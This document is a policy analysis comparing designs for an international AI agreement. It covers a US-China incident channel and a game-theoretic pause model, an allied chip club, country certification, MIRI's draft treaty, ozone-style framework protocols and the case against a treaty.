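The smallest useful agreement would have two members, the United States and China. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on talks about risks and benefits. The two governments used different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue".

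The channel is modest so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its models. But public statements did not include who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

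The most ambitious design is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They pause frontier development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

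Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses game theory to study how long such a pause could hold. In the model, one of two countries leads by six months, and either could secretly restart research. The other must detect this and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The less time it has, the more closely it must monitor its rival, which costs more.

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. But both countries' computing power keeps growing, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. Once that time falls below 6.89 months, voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile, because enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the pause.

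| Assumption | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, almost twice the longest of these. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and assumed national payoffs, so they can't predict a real agreement. The mechanism is more convincing. It suggests that negotiators should limit the growth of computing power as well as research, since that growth shortens the response time. It also gives an awkward argument for American chip controls, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

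Verification may also make an agreement more stable by reducing what a state gains from a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that a state could leave more suddenly if an agreement relied only on monitoring than if it physically locked the state's chips. But the other side could also leave right away, so a state that cheated could not build a large lead. This works only if cheating is detected almost immediately, because a decisive action might take only hours.

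*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the two countries should strike a bargain before either knows who will win, because each would value a guaranteed 20% of future power more than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. The argument is weaker if one side is already confident of winning. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and some in Washington may think that is enough to win. Any deal would also need safeguards that still work after the race ends, because the winner could break it.

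The main strength of a two-state agreement is that very few governments need to consent to it. Germany's coalition parties or a Russian delegate without instructions could not delay it. However, the United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, between Plan A's agreement and its planned restart, and any new president could withdraw, which would end the agreement. A treaty with many members might continue after one left.

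### A club of allies

Another design starts with friendly governments and rewards them with access to advanced chips, models or markets. The US-led coalition that AI executives proposed at Evian is one version. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy, whose members would agree on emission cuts and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In an AI club, members would follow common safety standards in return for access.

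The inducement could help a divided government decide. If a coalition party in Berlin withheld its consent, it would have to explain to German industry why companies elsewhere had better models. Abstaining would then have political consequences at home, which it rarely does now.

But the reward comes mainly from the United States, whose companies the standards most need to cover. A club that Washington runs can make Canada or Japan adopt American standards, but it gives the other members little power to hold Washington to them. It also does not directly constrain China, and excluding China might encourage Beijing to develop its own chips faster.

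American reversals would hurt the club more than American divisions would. Another order like the one against Anthropic in June could cut off members that had followed every rule. The allies could reduce this risk by making access a joint decision and contributing their own assets, such as Dutch chip-making machines. A president who withdrew American models would then put the supply of chips at risk as well. No government has publicly proposed this, and the Netherlands would have to be willing to face American retaliation.

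### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would pass if its own regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Having national regulators deal with the companies should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors will steal secrets. The proposal does not cover military AI.

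Several existing bodies work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and other countries can act on the results.

The most useful feature is that enforcement would become automatic. After a transition period, countries would have to write the trade penalties into their own laws to keep their certificates. Governments would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcement, whereas they normally have to coordinate to punish anyone. A cabinet that could not agree on changing its rules would leave them in force and stay certified. In the Council of the EU, the same deadlock makes it harder to pass a law.

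A new government that wanted out would have to repeal its law openly and lose market access, which would make leaving harder than leaving the Paris Agreement. But whether other states could impose that penalty depends on the country's size. They could plausibly shut out goods from a small country that offered unregulated data centres, but they could hardly do the same to the United States, because so many products now depend on American AI that the ban would amount to a trade war.

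Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group if broad agreement takes too long. Seven of the EU's trading partners might find that attractive, because certification could let their companies meet one set of standards instead of several. The EU's AI Act already makes access to a large market conditional on following rules for frontier models, although it checks developers rather than countries.

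### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. Its stated aim is to stop progress until it is safe, potentially for decades.

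The draft would work as follows:

- *Training.* Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and would need approval for runs above 10^22. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to sign off on each run.
- *Chips.* Members would place any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities.
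- *Research.* Members would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.
- *Outsiders.* Members would deny AI chips to non-members and could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone building superintelligence.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Neither country could loosen the limits alone, but tightening them would also be hard. The treaty's technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both countries agreed. The researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, if the research ban failed, a run at the 10^24 limit would after two years achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing. A country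 that wanted looser rules could therefore get them by refusing to update the limits.

The consensus rule also applies to surprise inspections, so each country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Inspectors would still be present at declared facilities, and both countries would use their intelligence services. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That rule would suit an AI agreement better, though it would need adjusting for a council of two, for example by letting either member order a limited number of inspections each year.

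The council could amend the text without other countries' consent, so they would have little power over it. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, given the influence of the two leaders. Some might, but the history of consensus in Geneva suggests that governments used to a veto will not readily give it up. India or France would probably demand a seat on the council, and each new member would add a veto.

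The draft restricts withdrawal more than most treaties do. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. This would strongly deter a small state, but if a new American president refused to comply, the other parties would have to either accept the refusal or attack American data centres. The researchers mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country disable the other's clusters. A president could still withdraw but would lose the computing power. However, the switches would be an obvious target for hackers, and few defence ministries would welcome them.

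The researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist today. They propose a staged approach that begins with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel of September 2026 could be seen as a very small first step.

### A framework first, and limits later

Governments could instead agree on general aims now and add binding limits in later protocols, as they did for ozone. The 1985 Vienna Convention contained no binding cuts, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, and members then tightened them repeatedly. DeSombre writes that the ozone negotiations began when both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. Both are also uncertain for AI.

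Under an unusual rule in the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member, including those that voted no. The original text also required that majority to represent at least half of members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Because members don't have to ratify these changes, a state that is divided at home can't block one by doing nothing. Adding new chemicals does require a new ratification.

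The same rule in an AI agreement could let members lower a training threshold as algorithms improved, without the US Senate having to approve each change. Senators accepted the rule for ozone in 1988, but they may be less willing to let other countries decide what American AI companies can build.

A framework would suit a divided government, which could sign general aims without settling its disputes. The same disputes could then return with each protocol. The Council of Europe's convention is already a framework of a kind, but its research exemption leaves out most models still in development, where the greatest frontier risks may arise.

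Finke would reverse the order because AI changes so much faster than the ozone layer did. Governments would limit computing power immediately and spend the next five years agreeing on the conditions for lifting the limit. A new organisation would propose those conditions. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a state could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that was roughly the shortest time in which anyone had built a frontier data centre, so a longer notice period might keep members in the agreement while an outsider caught up.

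A conventional framework imposes no limits if governments cannot agree on them, whereas Finke's plan keeps limits in place for at least five years even if governments deadlock. This gives companies and ministries that want the limits gone a reason to negotiate, but those companies would have an equally strong reason to prevent the plan from being adopted.

### The case against a treaty

One argument against a treaty is that national law can achieve most of what a treaty would. Since most leading developers are American, a US law on testing would cover more frontier models than a treaty the United States had not joined, and it would need far fewer Senate votes than ratifying one. Countries already agree on some dangers, such as AI-made bioweapons, and can act on these at home.

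This is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but a less convincing reason never to have one. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stops alone has about 12 months before the follower catches up, and it falls behind if it holds back longer. Some domestic rules made the leader safer but raised the risk for the world as a whole, because they slowed the leader late in the process, when the follower could catch up. These results depend on the rival continuing to race, which China may or may not do.

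A related argument is that deterrence could replace a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in 2025 that rival powers would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. But the threat works only if each side knows what the other is building and what would provoke an attack. Without agreed rules, governments are more likely to misjudge both, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

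Other critics think a treaty would do harm. Semafor reports that Plan A has drawn criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Even supporters accept that a treaty would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider the dangers of a race worse, including the possibility that a few people would control the most powerful technology ever made.

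The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a banned model may also learn about its military work. Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this security risk, so a pause may be less attractive to real governments than it is in the model.

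A treaty could also lock in the wrong rule. Governments can count chips and operations, but these are only proxies for what a model can do. If changing the measure requires consensus, a treaty might restrict harmless research for years while missing a dangerous model that used little computing power. Montreal's two-thirds rule would reduce this risk, but negotiators would have to agree to it at the start.

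How much these drawbacks matter to a government depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Finke notes that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections when their leaders feared nuclear war, and that John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba in 1962 at one in three or higher. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. While he is in office, the drawbacks are likely to decide the American position.
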